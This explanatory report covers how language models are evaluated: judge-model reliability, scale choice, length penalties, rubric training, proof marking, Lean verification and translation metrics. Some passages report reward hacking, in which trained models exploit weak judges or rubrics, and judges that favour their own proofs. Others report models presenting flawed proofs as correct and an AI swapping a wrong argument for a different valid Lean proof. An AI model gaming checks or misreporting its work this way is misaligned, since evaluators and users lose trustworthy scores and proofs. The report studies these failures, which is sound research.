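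Averaging several raters cancels some of the noise. If one rater has an ICC of $r$, the average of $k$ such raters has an ICC of $kr/(1+(k-1)r)$. An ICC of 0.5 for one rater becomes 0.86 for the average of six, so readers need to know whether a published ICC describes one rater or the average of several.

Evaluators usually check a model grader by comparing its agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. On 3,000 HealthBench examples, Agnoli and colleagues found a macro-F1 of 0.707 between GPT-4.1 and doctors, compared with 0.681 between one doctor and another. GPT-4.1 is about as good a grader as another doctor on this measure, but the doctors often disagreed with each other about whether a reply met a criterion.

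*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) sets a pass rule for this kind of comparison. The judge passes if its macro-F1 is at least the lower quartile of three senior physicians' values, or if the margin of error around its macro-F1 includes the physicians' average. The second condition is lenient because a smaller test has a wider margin of error, which makes it easier to pass.

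### Validity

Validity is how well a score measures what it is supposed to measure. If two people scored essays by counting words, their scores would be perfectly reliable but would measure only length.

A judge model can make a subtler version of this mistake. Kim and Kim (2024), in *Can Language Models Evaluate Human Written Text?*, had GPT-4-Turbo score 100 texts by 32 Korean students and asked the students whether its judgements were fair. The students accepted 95% of its judgements of descriptive essays but only 20% of its judgements of diaries. The model had lowered coherence and consistency scores for informal writing, though neither criterion concerned formality. The 20% is a rough figure because there were only five diaries and the students were assessing criticism of their own work.

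Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found much higher agreement in one case. They measured how often candidate judge models gave the same verdict on a criterion as the majority of three stronger models. GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, agreed 92.1% of the time on medical answers. The researchers then used it as the judge while training a small model to earn rubric points. Strong judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, but strong judges comparing the answers without it preferred the untrained model's.

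The gains were mainly in completeness and on criteria about whether something is present. Factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality fell. The judges therefore applied the rubric fairly consistently, but the rubric measured something narrower than quality. The judges without a rubric were also language models and may have had their own biases, so their preference is evidence of a problem but doesn't establish which answers were better.

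### Scoring with a judge model

A common recipe comes from Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*. To score a summary of a news article for coherence, an evaluator follows these steps:

1. **Prompt.** The evaluator tells the judge model that it will see a summary of an article and must rate it on one quality.
2. **Criteria.** The evaluator defines coherence on a scale from 1 to 5. A coherent summary is well organised and builds from one sentence to the next.
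3. **Reasoning.** The model writes its own instructions from these criteria, such as finding the article's main points and checking whether the summary presents them in a logical order.
4. **Score.** The evaluator adds the article and the summary, and the model fills in a form with a number.

The model writes out its reasoning before it sees the summary, then enters only a score on the form. Some other judges also explain each score. For example, the judge in Kim and Kim's study wrote feedback on the strengths and weaknesses of every text.

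Judge models tend to give whole numbers and to use one number too often. In Kim and Kim's study, 72 of the 100 texts got a 3 for fluency. This produces many ties between texts of different quality. G-Eval breaks the ties by using the probability $p(s_i)$ that the model gives to each possible score $s_i$:

$$\text{score}=\sum_i p(s_i)\,s_i.$$

Suppose 3 is the most probable score for each of two summaries. For the first, the model gives probabilities of 0.3 to a 2, 0.6 to a 3 and 0.1 to a 4, so the weighted score is 2.8. For the second, the probabilities are 0.05, 0.55 and 0.4, so the weighted score is 3.35. The researchers could not see GPT-4's probabilities at the time, so they asked it for each score 20 times and used the frequencies instead.

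When scoring summaries, G-Eval with GPT-4 had a rank correlation of 0.514 with existing human ratings. The correlation was 0.502 without the weighting and 0.500 without the written steps, so most of the result came from GPT-4 with a clear prompt. The weighting helped GPT-3.5 more, raising its correlation from 0.346 to 0.401. Measured by Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, both models did about as well or better without the weighting, which Liu and colleagues attribute to how tau handles ties.

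Evaluators still average the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge gives it. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) does this on a scale from 0 to 100, so a judge that gives 60% probability to 30 and 40% to 40 produces a score of 34. But the average can hide the judge's uncertainty, because a judge that is sure of a 3 and one that is split evenly between 1 and 5 both produce a 3.

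### Which scale to use

Li and colleagues tested whether the range of the scale affects the scores. Twelve graduate students and six judge models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 150 items from six benchmarks. Each scored every item three times, on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The table gives the ICC between the students' average and the models' average.

| Benchmark and task | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
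|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B, similarity of two sentences | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| MoralChoice, moral decisions | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| ToxiGen, toxic language | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| SummEval, summaries | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| MT-Bench, open-ended questions | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |
| All items together | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |

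Agreement between the students and the models was highest on the 0–5 scale, both overall and in four of the six benchmarks, but its lead over 0–100 was only 0.013, on 150 items. Agreement was lower on 0–10 than on 0–5 mainly among the six male students, for whom it fell from 0.839 to 0.751, compared with 0.831 to 0.805 for the six female students. The men also agreed less with each other on 0–10, so a few inconsistent raters could account for much of the drop. Everyone could use fractions on every scale, so the experiment compared numerical ranges and doesn't show that six levels work better than 101.

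Agreement depended much more on the task than on the scale. It was around 0.9 for sentence similarity and between 0.4 and 0.6 for summaries, whichever scale the raters used. Combining the tasks into one figure hides this difference, an effect Li and colleagues call a "reliability illusion". On the 0–5 scale, the panel of six models had a reliability of 0.944 over all the items but 0.573 on summaries, where the students reached 0.930. If these figures are for the panels' average scores, the formula for panels implies a reliability of only about 0.18 for a single model scoring summaries.

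Evaluators also can't safely convert scores from one scale to another. When the researchers rescaled each model's scores and compared them across the three scales, the average intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.958 for moral decisions but 0.740 for open-ended questions. A model that gives an answer 4 out of 5 might therefore not give it 80 out of 100.

### Position and length

In their review of earlier research, Li and colleagues note that judge models often favour longer answers and options that come later in a list. Judge models can also favour their own output, and human raters are similarly biased towards assertive prose.

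Position bias can make one of two equally good systems appear better. Suppose the judge picks the second answer 60% of the time. If the evaluator always shows system A's answer second, A appears to win 60% of comparisons, a lead of about 70 points on the chess scale. The standard remedy is to show each pair in both orders and average the results, or to count a win only if the judge picks the same answer both times.

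Length is harder to deal with because a longer answer may really be better. It may also just meet more of a rubric's criteria by mentioning more things. HealthBench Professional, a later OpenAI benchmark, subtracts a penalty. If $s$ is the original score and $\ell$ is the answer's length in characters, the adjusted score is

$$s_{\text{len}}=s-c(\ell-2000),\qquad c=2.94\times10^{-5}.$$

An answer of 4,400 characters loses about 0.07, or 7 points out of 100, and one shorter than 2,000 characters gains a little.

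The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a medical model, uses the same formula on HealthBench Hard with a larger penalty, $c=7.84\times10^{-5}$. After adjustment, KMed-31B scores 25.25 and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 41.21. Their answers averaged about 4,100 and 1,700 characters, respectively. Undoing the adjustment gives original scores of about 41.7 for KMed-31B and 38.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the adjustment reversed the models' order.

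The formula does not distinguish useful detail from padding, so the ranking depends partly on the benchmark designers' choice of $c$. Developers can also adjust the length of answers to suit the formula. *MDIA* (2026) describes a medical system whose developers told it to aim for a certain length and cut its average answer from 4,383 to 2,789 characters. This reduces the penalty by 4.7 points even if the answers are no better. The developers also found that answers under 2,000 characters had the lowest rubric scores, because they left out things the rubric required.

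### Testing a score on damaged answers

Evaluators can check a scoring method without collecting new human ratings by adding errors to good answers, so that they know in advance which answers should score lower. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, in *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?* ("Can We Trust the Judges?", 2025), did this with 100 questions from Google users and reference answers from Wikipedia. A language model paraphrased each answer and then changed more and more of its facts, giving five versions, from A0 with no errors to A4 with the most.

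In one example, the reference answer says that the United States adopted the Declaration of Independence on 4 July 1776 and was no longer under British rule. A1 changes the date to 5 August, and A2 also changes the year to 1781. By A4, the country is called "the United States of the Colonies" and has left Spanish rule, but every version is still fluent.

The researchers compared judge models that score a whole answer with methods that split it into claims and check each against the reference. An ideal method's scores would fall steadily as errors increased, giving a correlation of −1 with the level of damage. Six judge models had correlations between −0.62 and −0.74. RAGAS, a claim-checking method, reached −0.87 using GPT-4o-mini. Llama 3.3 70B had a correlation of −0.74 as a judge and −0.83 when it only split the text into claims and a smaller model checked them, so the method mattered as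 well as the model.

The test favours methods that count claims, because the researchers made the answer worse by changing one group of facts after another. It can also penalise a reasonable judge. The question in the example was which country the United States won its independence from, and every version up to A3 still answers it correctly. A judge that scored mainly on that answer would barely lower its score until A4, so its correlation would be weaker.

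Two people also checked whether the automatic damage was as good as damage done by a human expert. They compared the two on 80 pairs of answers and gave the same verdict on 41 (51%). Both said "both are good" so often that chance alone would have given 45% agreement, so kappa was only 0.113. They had opposite preferences on just two pairs, and the low kappa mainly reflects how hard the versions were to tell apart.

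### Training on the score

A score that works well for comparing finished systems can stop working once developers train a system to raise it, because training can exploit any gap between the score and real quality. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured this effect in medicine. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, using the weighted sum of rubric points as its reward. They then scored it on HealthBench's usual criteria and on a separate set written by doctors and not used in training. The separate criteria concern whether the reply gets the main decision right, for example by making clear that the user needs emergency care.

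| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Usual HealthBench criteria | 26.6 | 32.1 |
| Doctors' separate criteria | 54.1 | 26.0 |

One judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gave all four scores, so the opposite trends come from what it checked. A judge that was always too generous couldn't produce them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out, for a similar comparison between two judges, that a fixed bias shifts each curve by a constant, so it can't make one rise while the other falls.

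The trained model's answers were four times as long. When told only "My baby has a fever", it wrote 10,900 characters and met neither of the doctors' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in a long text. But cutting the answers by 42% did not change the score on the doctors' criteria, so length was not the main cause.

The researchers blame the weighted sum, because a reminder to drink water can earn as much as the right decision about how urgent a case is and is far easier to write. They tested this by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases. Naming a specific item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. The neck-pain example has the same weakness, because the tip about phone calls outweighs the missing warning.

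They then grouped the criteria so that a reply earned a group's points only if it met every criterion in the group. They also gave each group a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that would cancel its points. A model trained this way scored 35.0 on the usual criteria and 36.8 on the doctors'. Both scores are higher than those of the model trained with the ordinary rubric, but the second is still well below the untrained model's 54.1 on the doctors' criteria.

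A model in training can also learn to exploit a weak judge. Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge on medical questions. Of the criteria that the model newly earned credit for at each stage, the share that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake was to give credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part.

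Training on a rubric doesn't always make answers worse or longer. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, judges that saw no rubric almost always preferred the trained model's creative writing to the untrained model's. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that rubric training shortened a medical model's average answer from 683 tokens to 364. It also warns that a shorter answer can still exploit a rubric, and recommends testing trained models on independent criteria written by people.

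## Mathematics: correct answers, sound proofs and partial credit

Doctors write rubrics for medical advice because it rarely has a single right answer. Many mathematical problems do have one, so a program can mark a model's answer without relying on anyone's judgement. But a right answer doesn't show that the reasoning behind it is sound. Suppose a library charges 20p for each day a book is late after the first. A book due on 3 March comes back on 10 March, and two chatbots work out the fine.

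| Chatbot | Working | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 − 3 = 6, so the book is six days late. 6 × 20p = £1.20. | £1.20 |
| B | 10 − 3 = 7, so the book is seven days late. The first day is free, which leaves six. 6 × 20p = £1.10. | £1.10 |

The correct fine is £1.20. Chatbot A subtracts wrongly and then forgets the free day, and the two errors cancel out. Chatbot B applies the rule correctly and makes its only mistake in the last multiplication. An evaluator who matches final answers gives A full marks and B none.

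### Answers, steps and whole proofs

Matching final answers takes little effort and works well for large tests, but the problems must have short answers, so it can't be used to grade proofs.

An evaluator can mark each step instead. Calculating the fine takes three steps: counting the days, removing the free one and multiplying. A gets only the multiplication right, so it scores 1 out of 3, while B gets the other two steps right and scores 2. Some evaluators also record which step goes wrong first, because later steps may depend on it.

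Even a solution with no false step can leave out most of the proof. Problem 5 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad concerns the fraction

$$\frac{\binom{n}{0}^{k}+\binom{n}{1}^{k}+\cdots+\binom{n}{n}^{k}}{n+1}.$$

Contestants had to find every positive whole number $k$ that makes this fraction a whole number for every positive $n$. The answer is every even $k$. When $n=2$, the fraction is $(1+2^k+1)/3$, which is a whole number only if $k$ is even, so no odd $k$ works. Someone who stopped there and guessed that all even $k$ work would have the right answer without doing the hard part, which is proving that every even $k$ works for every $n$.

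Olympiad markers deal with this by scoring the whole proof from 0 to 7. A complete proof earns all 7 points, and significant progress earns some of those points. A marking scheme sets out in advance what each piece of progress is worth, so the argument with $n=2$ might earn a single point.

### *Proof or Bluff?*

By early 2025, leading models matched top human contestants in competitions that mark only numerical answers. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, tested whether such models could also write proofs. They began testing within hours of the release of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, so the models then available could not have learned its solutions in training. In all, they ran 11 models four times on each of the six problems.

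The four markers had either competed for their countries at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the last stage of team selection. They checked solutions from online forums, then used them to write marking schemes. Two of them independently marked each proof.

Out of 42 points, an updated version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 12.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro 10.3, o3 9.1 and o4-mini 8.0. None of the other seven models scored more than 2.0. The top four earned most of their points on the two easiest problems, and on problem 5 the best average was 0.3 out of 7. Three of the top four were released after the problems became public, and the markers did not grade any of the top four's proofs fully anonymously. These weaknesses make the gap between the top four and the rest less certain, but they don't explain why all the scores were low.

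The first error in a solution was most often bad logic, such as an unjustified step. o3-mini often labelled an essential step "trivial" and left it unproved. Other solutions generalized from a few small cases without proof. Human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem, but the models almost always presented their solutions as correct. The exceptions were two attempts at problem 2 in which o3 wrote that it could not give a rigorous solution.

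Training on final answers may have caused some of the errors. On problem 5, the model QwQ worked out that all even numbers qualify, but boxed only the number 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues attribute this to training in which the reward depends on a single boxed answer.

They also asked three models to mark the proofs, giving each one the marking scheme, a verified solution and an example of marking. The table shows some of the average totals out of 42. The last row is calculated from the full results.

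| Model that wrote the proofs | Human markers | Claude 3.7 | o3-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | 12.6 | 15.2 | 18.4 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.3 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| Claude 3.7 | 1.5 | 18.4 | 19.0 | 2.0 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 18.8 | 23.8 | 7.1 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 17.1 | 19.5 | 11.1 |
| Average of all 11 models | 4.6 | 17.5 | 18.7 | 9.4 |

o3-mini gave its own proofs about 22 times as many points as the human markers did, and it ranked QwQ first. o4-mini was much closer to the human markers, but it still gave about twice as many points on average. It also favoured proofs by OpenAI models, giving them 41.3% more points.

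### Stronger provers and better markers

Models improved quickly after that. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced a gold-medal-level score of 35 out of 42 points at that year's IMO. The olympiad's coordinators marked Google DeepMind's proofs, while OpenAI had three former medallists mark its proofs.

Research problems are harder to mark because few people know enough to do it. In February 2026, OpenAI published a model's attempts at First Proof, a set of ten problems by leading experts. OpenAI acknowledges in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after hearing from experts, OpenAI considered at least five of the attempts likely to be correct. OpenAI had also been confident of another attempt that turned out to be wrong.

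Expert marking is slow, so researchers have tried to build automatic markers that agree with experts. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) introduces IMO-Bench, which has separate tests for short answers, whole proofs and the marking of other people's proofs (IMO-GradingBench). The paper's automatic marker for short answers was 98.9% accurate, and its marker for proofs had a correlation of 0.93 to 0.96 with expert scores. For most models, a correct short answer did not necessarily mean correct reasoning.

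Based on the totals in *Proof or Bluff?*, the correlation with human marks is about 0.65 for o4-mini and 0.18 for o3-mini. The newer o4-mini therefore appears to be a much better marker, although the two models marked different proofs. But an ordinary correlation doesn't show whether a marker is too generous to every proof.

*Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) warns that automatic marking of this kind can be less accurate on proofs written by AI. The researchers therefore had IMO medallists, competition problem writers and mathematicians mark two full runs of their system, one using Gemini 2.5 Pro and the other Gemini 3 Pro. The experts' marks placed the system second on the advanced proof problems, behind Aletheia, an unreleased Google DeepMind model. The researchers recommend treating any gap between the automatic and expert marks as a possible sign of reward hacking, in which a system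 raises its score without improving its proofs.

### Training a prover and a verifier together

Rewarding correct final answers would reinforce chatbot A's cancelling errors as much as valid reasoning. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model trained to write and check whole proofs. Its developers train a verifier to find faults in proofs, then use the verifier's assessments to train a prover to write them. They also reward the prover for finding and fixing faults before it submits a proof.

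As the prover improves, the remaining faults in its proofs become harder to spot, so the verifier has to improve too. The developers alternate between training the two. They use more computing power to check and automatically label difficult proofs, then train the verifier on those labels.

A verifier can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. For example, it might correctly reject chatbot A's solution but blame the multiplication, even though 6 × 20p is £1.20. A prover trained on such feedback would learn to change steps that are already correct. The developers therefore add meta-verification, which checks the verifier's criticisms, and they report that it removed most of the false ones.

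The automatic labels make this training cheaper because they need no human annotation. They also make it riskier, because the prover could learn to exploit faults that the verifier misses, as Mahmoud and colleagues' medical model did with a weak judge.

### What Lean guarantees

Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and their proofs. A program checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and results already proved. Lean's keyword `sorry` stands in for a missing part of a proof, so a finished proof can't contain it. A Lean proof either passes or fails, and Petrov and colleagues consider the lack of partial credit too harsh on reasoning that is mostly correct.

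When a proof passes, it establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to decide whether that statement expresses what the mathematician meant. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, use a small theorem as an example: if $p(x)=x^3-x^2-x+1$, then $p(x)\geq0$ for every real number $x\geq-1$. In Lean, the statement could be

```lean
theorem p_nonneg (x : ℝ) (h : -1 ≤ x) :
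    0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1
```

Suppose a translator replaced `ℝ`, the real numbers, with `ℕ`, the whole numbers from 0 upwards, and dropped the condition on $x$ because whole numbers always meet it. In Lean, every operation would then give another whole number, which can't be below zero. The proof would be trivial and Lean would accept it, but it would prove nothing about the original theorem.

Real formalisations contain mistakes of this kind. The company Harmonic tried Aristotle, its system for writing Lean proofs, on open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to the mathematician John Baez, Aristotle found a trivial proof for problem 480 by exploiting an error in the formal statement. A problem's author can also make such a mistake. According to a comment quoted on Hacker News, Erdős stated problem 124 in three papers but left out a key hypothesis in two of them, which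 made the problem follow from a known result. Aristotle proved this easier version.

Statements therefore need human review even when proofs don't. The maintainers of the Lean AI formalization leaderboard use a program to verify solutions but carefully review new problems before accepting them. Review matters most for unsolved problems, because they have no known answer to compare with. Epoch AI has a benchmark of 68 open Erdős problems, each with its own Lean statement.

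### When the Lean proof differs from the written one

Even when the Lean statement matches the theorem, a valid Lean proof doesn't show that the written proof is right. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of the theorem about $p(x)$ and asked it to put that argument into Lean. The proof factorises $p(x)$ as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ and claims that both factors are nonnegative. In fact $p(x)=(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and $x-1$ is negative whenever $x$ is below 1. The chatbot instead returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factors, so anyone who took it as a check on the written proof would have approved a wrong argument.

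This happens because the AI keeps revising the Lean version until the program accepts it. Nothing in that process checks whether the argument still matches the original, and if the original is wrong, only a different argument can pass.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in a much more important proof. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. It released a written paper and a Lean version. One lemma in the paper concerns a function $G$ calculated from another function $F$. If $\|F\|_r$ is the largest size reached by $F$ or any of its derivatives up to order $r$, the paper states that

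$$\|G\|_m \leq C_m\|F\|_{m+4}.$$

The closest Lean result has $m+5$ in place of $m+4$, which makes it weaker because it requires control of one more derivative of $F$. Its proof also uses a different argument.

Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean code doesn't check the paper's lemma, so mathematicians should review the paper as they would any other. They don't claim the lemma is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen, who led the study, thinks the Lean code does give a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

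The study also argues that no algorithm could resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, which would make perfectly faithful translation impossible to automate. This claim concerns the hardest cases, so it can't be used to estimate how often ordinary translations go wrong. The Navier–Stokes examples are better evidence of a practical problem, although there are only two.

### The 722 manuscripts

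On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts produced by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. If each family has one main result, about 215 main results had no Lean version.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. In the library exercise, an error like this would count as one wrong step out of three, but in research it can invalidate every result that depends on it. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* lists corrections to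 proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Formal checking can catch sign errors but not missing citations.

It also can't show that a result is new or worth having. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes how people wrote them up with the model's help, and how the model then formalised every argument in Lean. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. A year earlier, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the solutions were already in the literature, and that "open" on the website listing the problems meant only that its maintainer didn't know of a solution.

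Someone also has to decide which manuscripts are worth checking. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 in his area, number theory. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he found seven relevant, and only one of them formally verified.

Readers outside OpenAI can't work out how often its unreleased model claims a proof that turns out to be wrong. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, so the published results are a selection. Andrew Sutherland of MIT wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). He expects most of the published proofs to be correct or fixable,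 but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Some of the manuscripts are too badly written for experts to check. A mathematician writing in ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. The quality varies, though. Infobae also quotes a mathematician who found that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better than before.

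Outside checking lags behind the most ambitious results. One manuscript presents a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a *Financial Times* article, reported in late November that the proof had still not been checked. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said the result had removed technical difficulties from his own work, but he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof.

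## Grammar and translation: from acceptable sentences to weighted errors

Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it, and linguists have traditionally sorted sentences in much the same way. Syntax textbooks put an asterisk before a sentence that speakers reject, such as "The books is late", and leave acceptable sentences unmarked.

### Acceptable or unacceptable

Alex Warstadt, Amanpreet Singh and Samuel Bowman turned these verdicts into a test in *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (2019). Their Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA) contains 10,657 English sentences from 23 linguistics books and articles, each labelled acceptable or unacceptable according to the publication it came from. Evaluators train a classifier on most of the sentences and test it on the rest.

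About 70% of the sentences are acceptable, so a program that accepts everything is right 70% of the time. CoLA avoids rewarding this by using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). If $TP$ and $FP$ are the numbers of good and bad sentences that the classifier accepts, and $TN$ and $FN$ are the numbers of bad and good sentences that it rejects, then

$$\text{MCC}=\frac{TP\times TN-FP\times FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}.$$

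A perfect classifier has an MCC of 1, and one that accepts everything gets 0 by convention. If a classifier accepts 63 of 70 good sentences and 12 of 30 bad ones, its accuracy is 81%, but its MCC is only 0.53. The labels are also open to dispute. When linguistics students judged a sample of the dataset's sentences, their majority verdict differed from the published one about 13% of the time.

BLiMP, which Warstadt, Alicia Parrish and colleagues released in 2020, uses pairs of sentences instead. It has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, and each set tests one point of English grammar. The sentences in a pair are almost identical, but only one is acceptable, as in "The books on that shelf are late" and "The books on that shelf is late." The evaluator computes the probability the model gives each sentence and marks the pair correct if the acceptable one is more probable. The evaluator doesn't ask the model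 which sentence is right, because a model's reports about its own knowledge of grammar raise separate problems. GPT-2 got about 80% of the pairs right, and individual people got about 89%.

Comparing probabilities works here because the two sentences have the same length and nearly the same words. It works much less well for sentences that have little in common.

### Degrees of acceptability

Jey Han Lau, Alexander Clark and Shalom Lappin argued in *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability* (2017) that acceptability comes in degrees. They used Google Translate to translate English sentences from the British National Corpus into Norwegian, Spanish, Chinese or Japanese and back, to produce sentences with varying amounts of damage. Crowdworkers rated how natural 2,500 sentences sounded, using a yes-or-no choice, a four-point scale or a slider. The average ratings from the three methods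 agreed closely and spread across the whole range instead of forming separate groups of good and bad sentences.

Lau and colleagues then tried to predict the ratings from language models' probabilities. They corrected for sentence length and word frequency with a measure called SLOR, which Adam Pauls and Dan Klein had introduced in 2012:

$$\text{SLOR}(s)=\frac{\log P_m(s)-\log P_u(s)}{|s|}.$$

Here $P_m(s)$ is the probability the model gives to sentence $s$, and $|s|$ is the number of words in $s$. $P_u(s)$ is the probability of $s$ if each word were drawn at random according to how common it is, so it ignores word order. The table uses invented values and base-10 logarithms.

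| Sentence | Words | $\log P_m$ | $\log P_u$ | SLOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The library closed. | 3 | −7 | −10 | 1.0 |
| The apiary closed. | 3 | −10 | −13 | 1.0 |
| The library closed because the roof of the hall leaked. | 10 | −22 | −32 | 1.0 |
| Library the closed. | 3 | −9.4 | −10 | 0.2 |

The scrambled sentence has a higher raw probability than the one about the apiary because "apiary" is a rare word. The ten-word sentence has the lowest because each extra word multiplies the total by another number below 1. Dividing by length alone, as perplexity in effect does, corrects for length but not for rare words, so the scrambled sentence still averages −3.1 per word, compared with −3.3 for the apiary. SLOR separates the three good sentences from the bad one. In the experiment, too, corrected scores matched people's ratings considerably better than raw probability did. SLOR can still score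 a stock phrase above an equally well-formed fresh sentence, because the phrase's word order is easier for the model to predict.

Lau and colleagues took the ratings as evidence that knowledge of grammar is itself probabilistic. But graded judgements don't prove that grammar is graded. In 1983, Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman found that people rate 3 as a better example of an odd number than 447, although every whole number is either odd or not. Lau and colleagues anticipated this objection. When they asked people to judge whether numbers were even, the answers clustered at the ends of the scale, while judgements of body weight spread out, as the sentence ratings did.

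That helps their case, but a sentence can sound bad for reasons other than grammar. "The book the reader the librarian knows borrowed is late" follows the rules of English, yet most people lose track halfway through. A yes-or-no grammar combined with limited memory could therefore produce graded ratings. *Colorless Green Ideas Do Sleep Furiously* (Sprouse et al., 2018) also tested two of the probabilistic models on linguists' own examples. The models explained between 13% and 31% of the gradation in people's ratings, but they covered 43–49% less of the data than existing syntactic theories at sorting sentences into acceptable and unacceptable. An evaluator can use graded ratings without settling the dispute, because the ratings measure how acceptable a sentence is to readers, whatever the cause.

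### Smooth but wrong, clumsy but right

A translation has to be both acceptable in its own language and faithful to the original. Suppose a German library posts the notice "Die Bibliothek bleibt ab Montag bis auf Weiteres geschlossen," which means "The library will be closed from Monday until further notice." One system writes a smooth English sentence that reverses the meaning, and another writes a clumsy one that keeps it.

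Professional raters often score translations with Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). As *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) describes, a rater marks the words that contain each error, then gives the error a category, such as accuracy, fluency, terminology or style, and a severity. The evaluator converts the severities into penalties and adds them up. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, a minor error generally adds 1 point to the penalty and a major error adds 5.

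| Translation | Marked words | Category | Severity | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The library will be open from Monday until further notice." | open | Accuracy | Major | 5 |
| "Library stays from the Monday until further notice closed." | Library (missing article) | Fluency | Minor | 1 |
| | the Monday | Fluency | Minor | 1 |
| | closed (word order) | Fluency | Minor | 1 |

The clumsy translation has the lower total penalty, 3 compared with 5. A reader who knew no German would probably have chosen the other one and arrived when the doors were locked.

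The result depends on the weights. With three more minor errors, the clumsy translation would have a penalty of 6 and lose to the smooth one, which has 5, even though readers would still learn from it that the library is closed. Weighted medical rubrics have the same weakness. One remedy is to add up adequacy errors (those that affect faithfulness to the original) and fluency errors separately, as *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* does with MQM ratings from WMT. The smooth translation then has a penalty of 5 for adequacy and 0 for fluency, while the clumsy one has 0 and 3.

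### BLEU and its successors

Marking errors by hand is slow, so for many years researchers relied on BLEU, which Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM introduced in 2002. BLEU compares a translation with a human reference translation by counting shared n-grams, which are runs of $n$ words. If $p_n$ is the share of the translation's n-grams that also occur in the reference, then

$$\text{BLEU}=b\,(p_1p_2p_3p_4)^{1/4},$$

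where $b$ is a penalty for translations shorter than the reference. With the English meaning given above as the reference, and ignoring capitals and punctuation, the smooth translation shares 9 of its 10 words, 7 of its 9 pairs, 5 of its 8 triples and 3 of its 7 runs of four. Its BLEU score is 0.66. The clumsy one shares 8 of its 9 words but few of its longer runs, and scores 0.32. BLEU therefore gives the translation that reverses the meaning twice the score of the faithful one.

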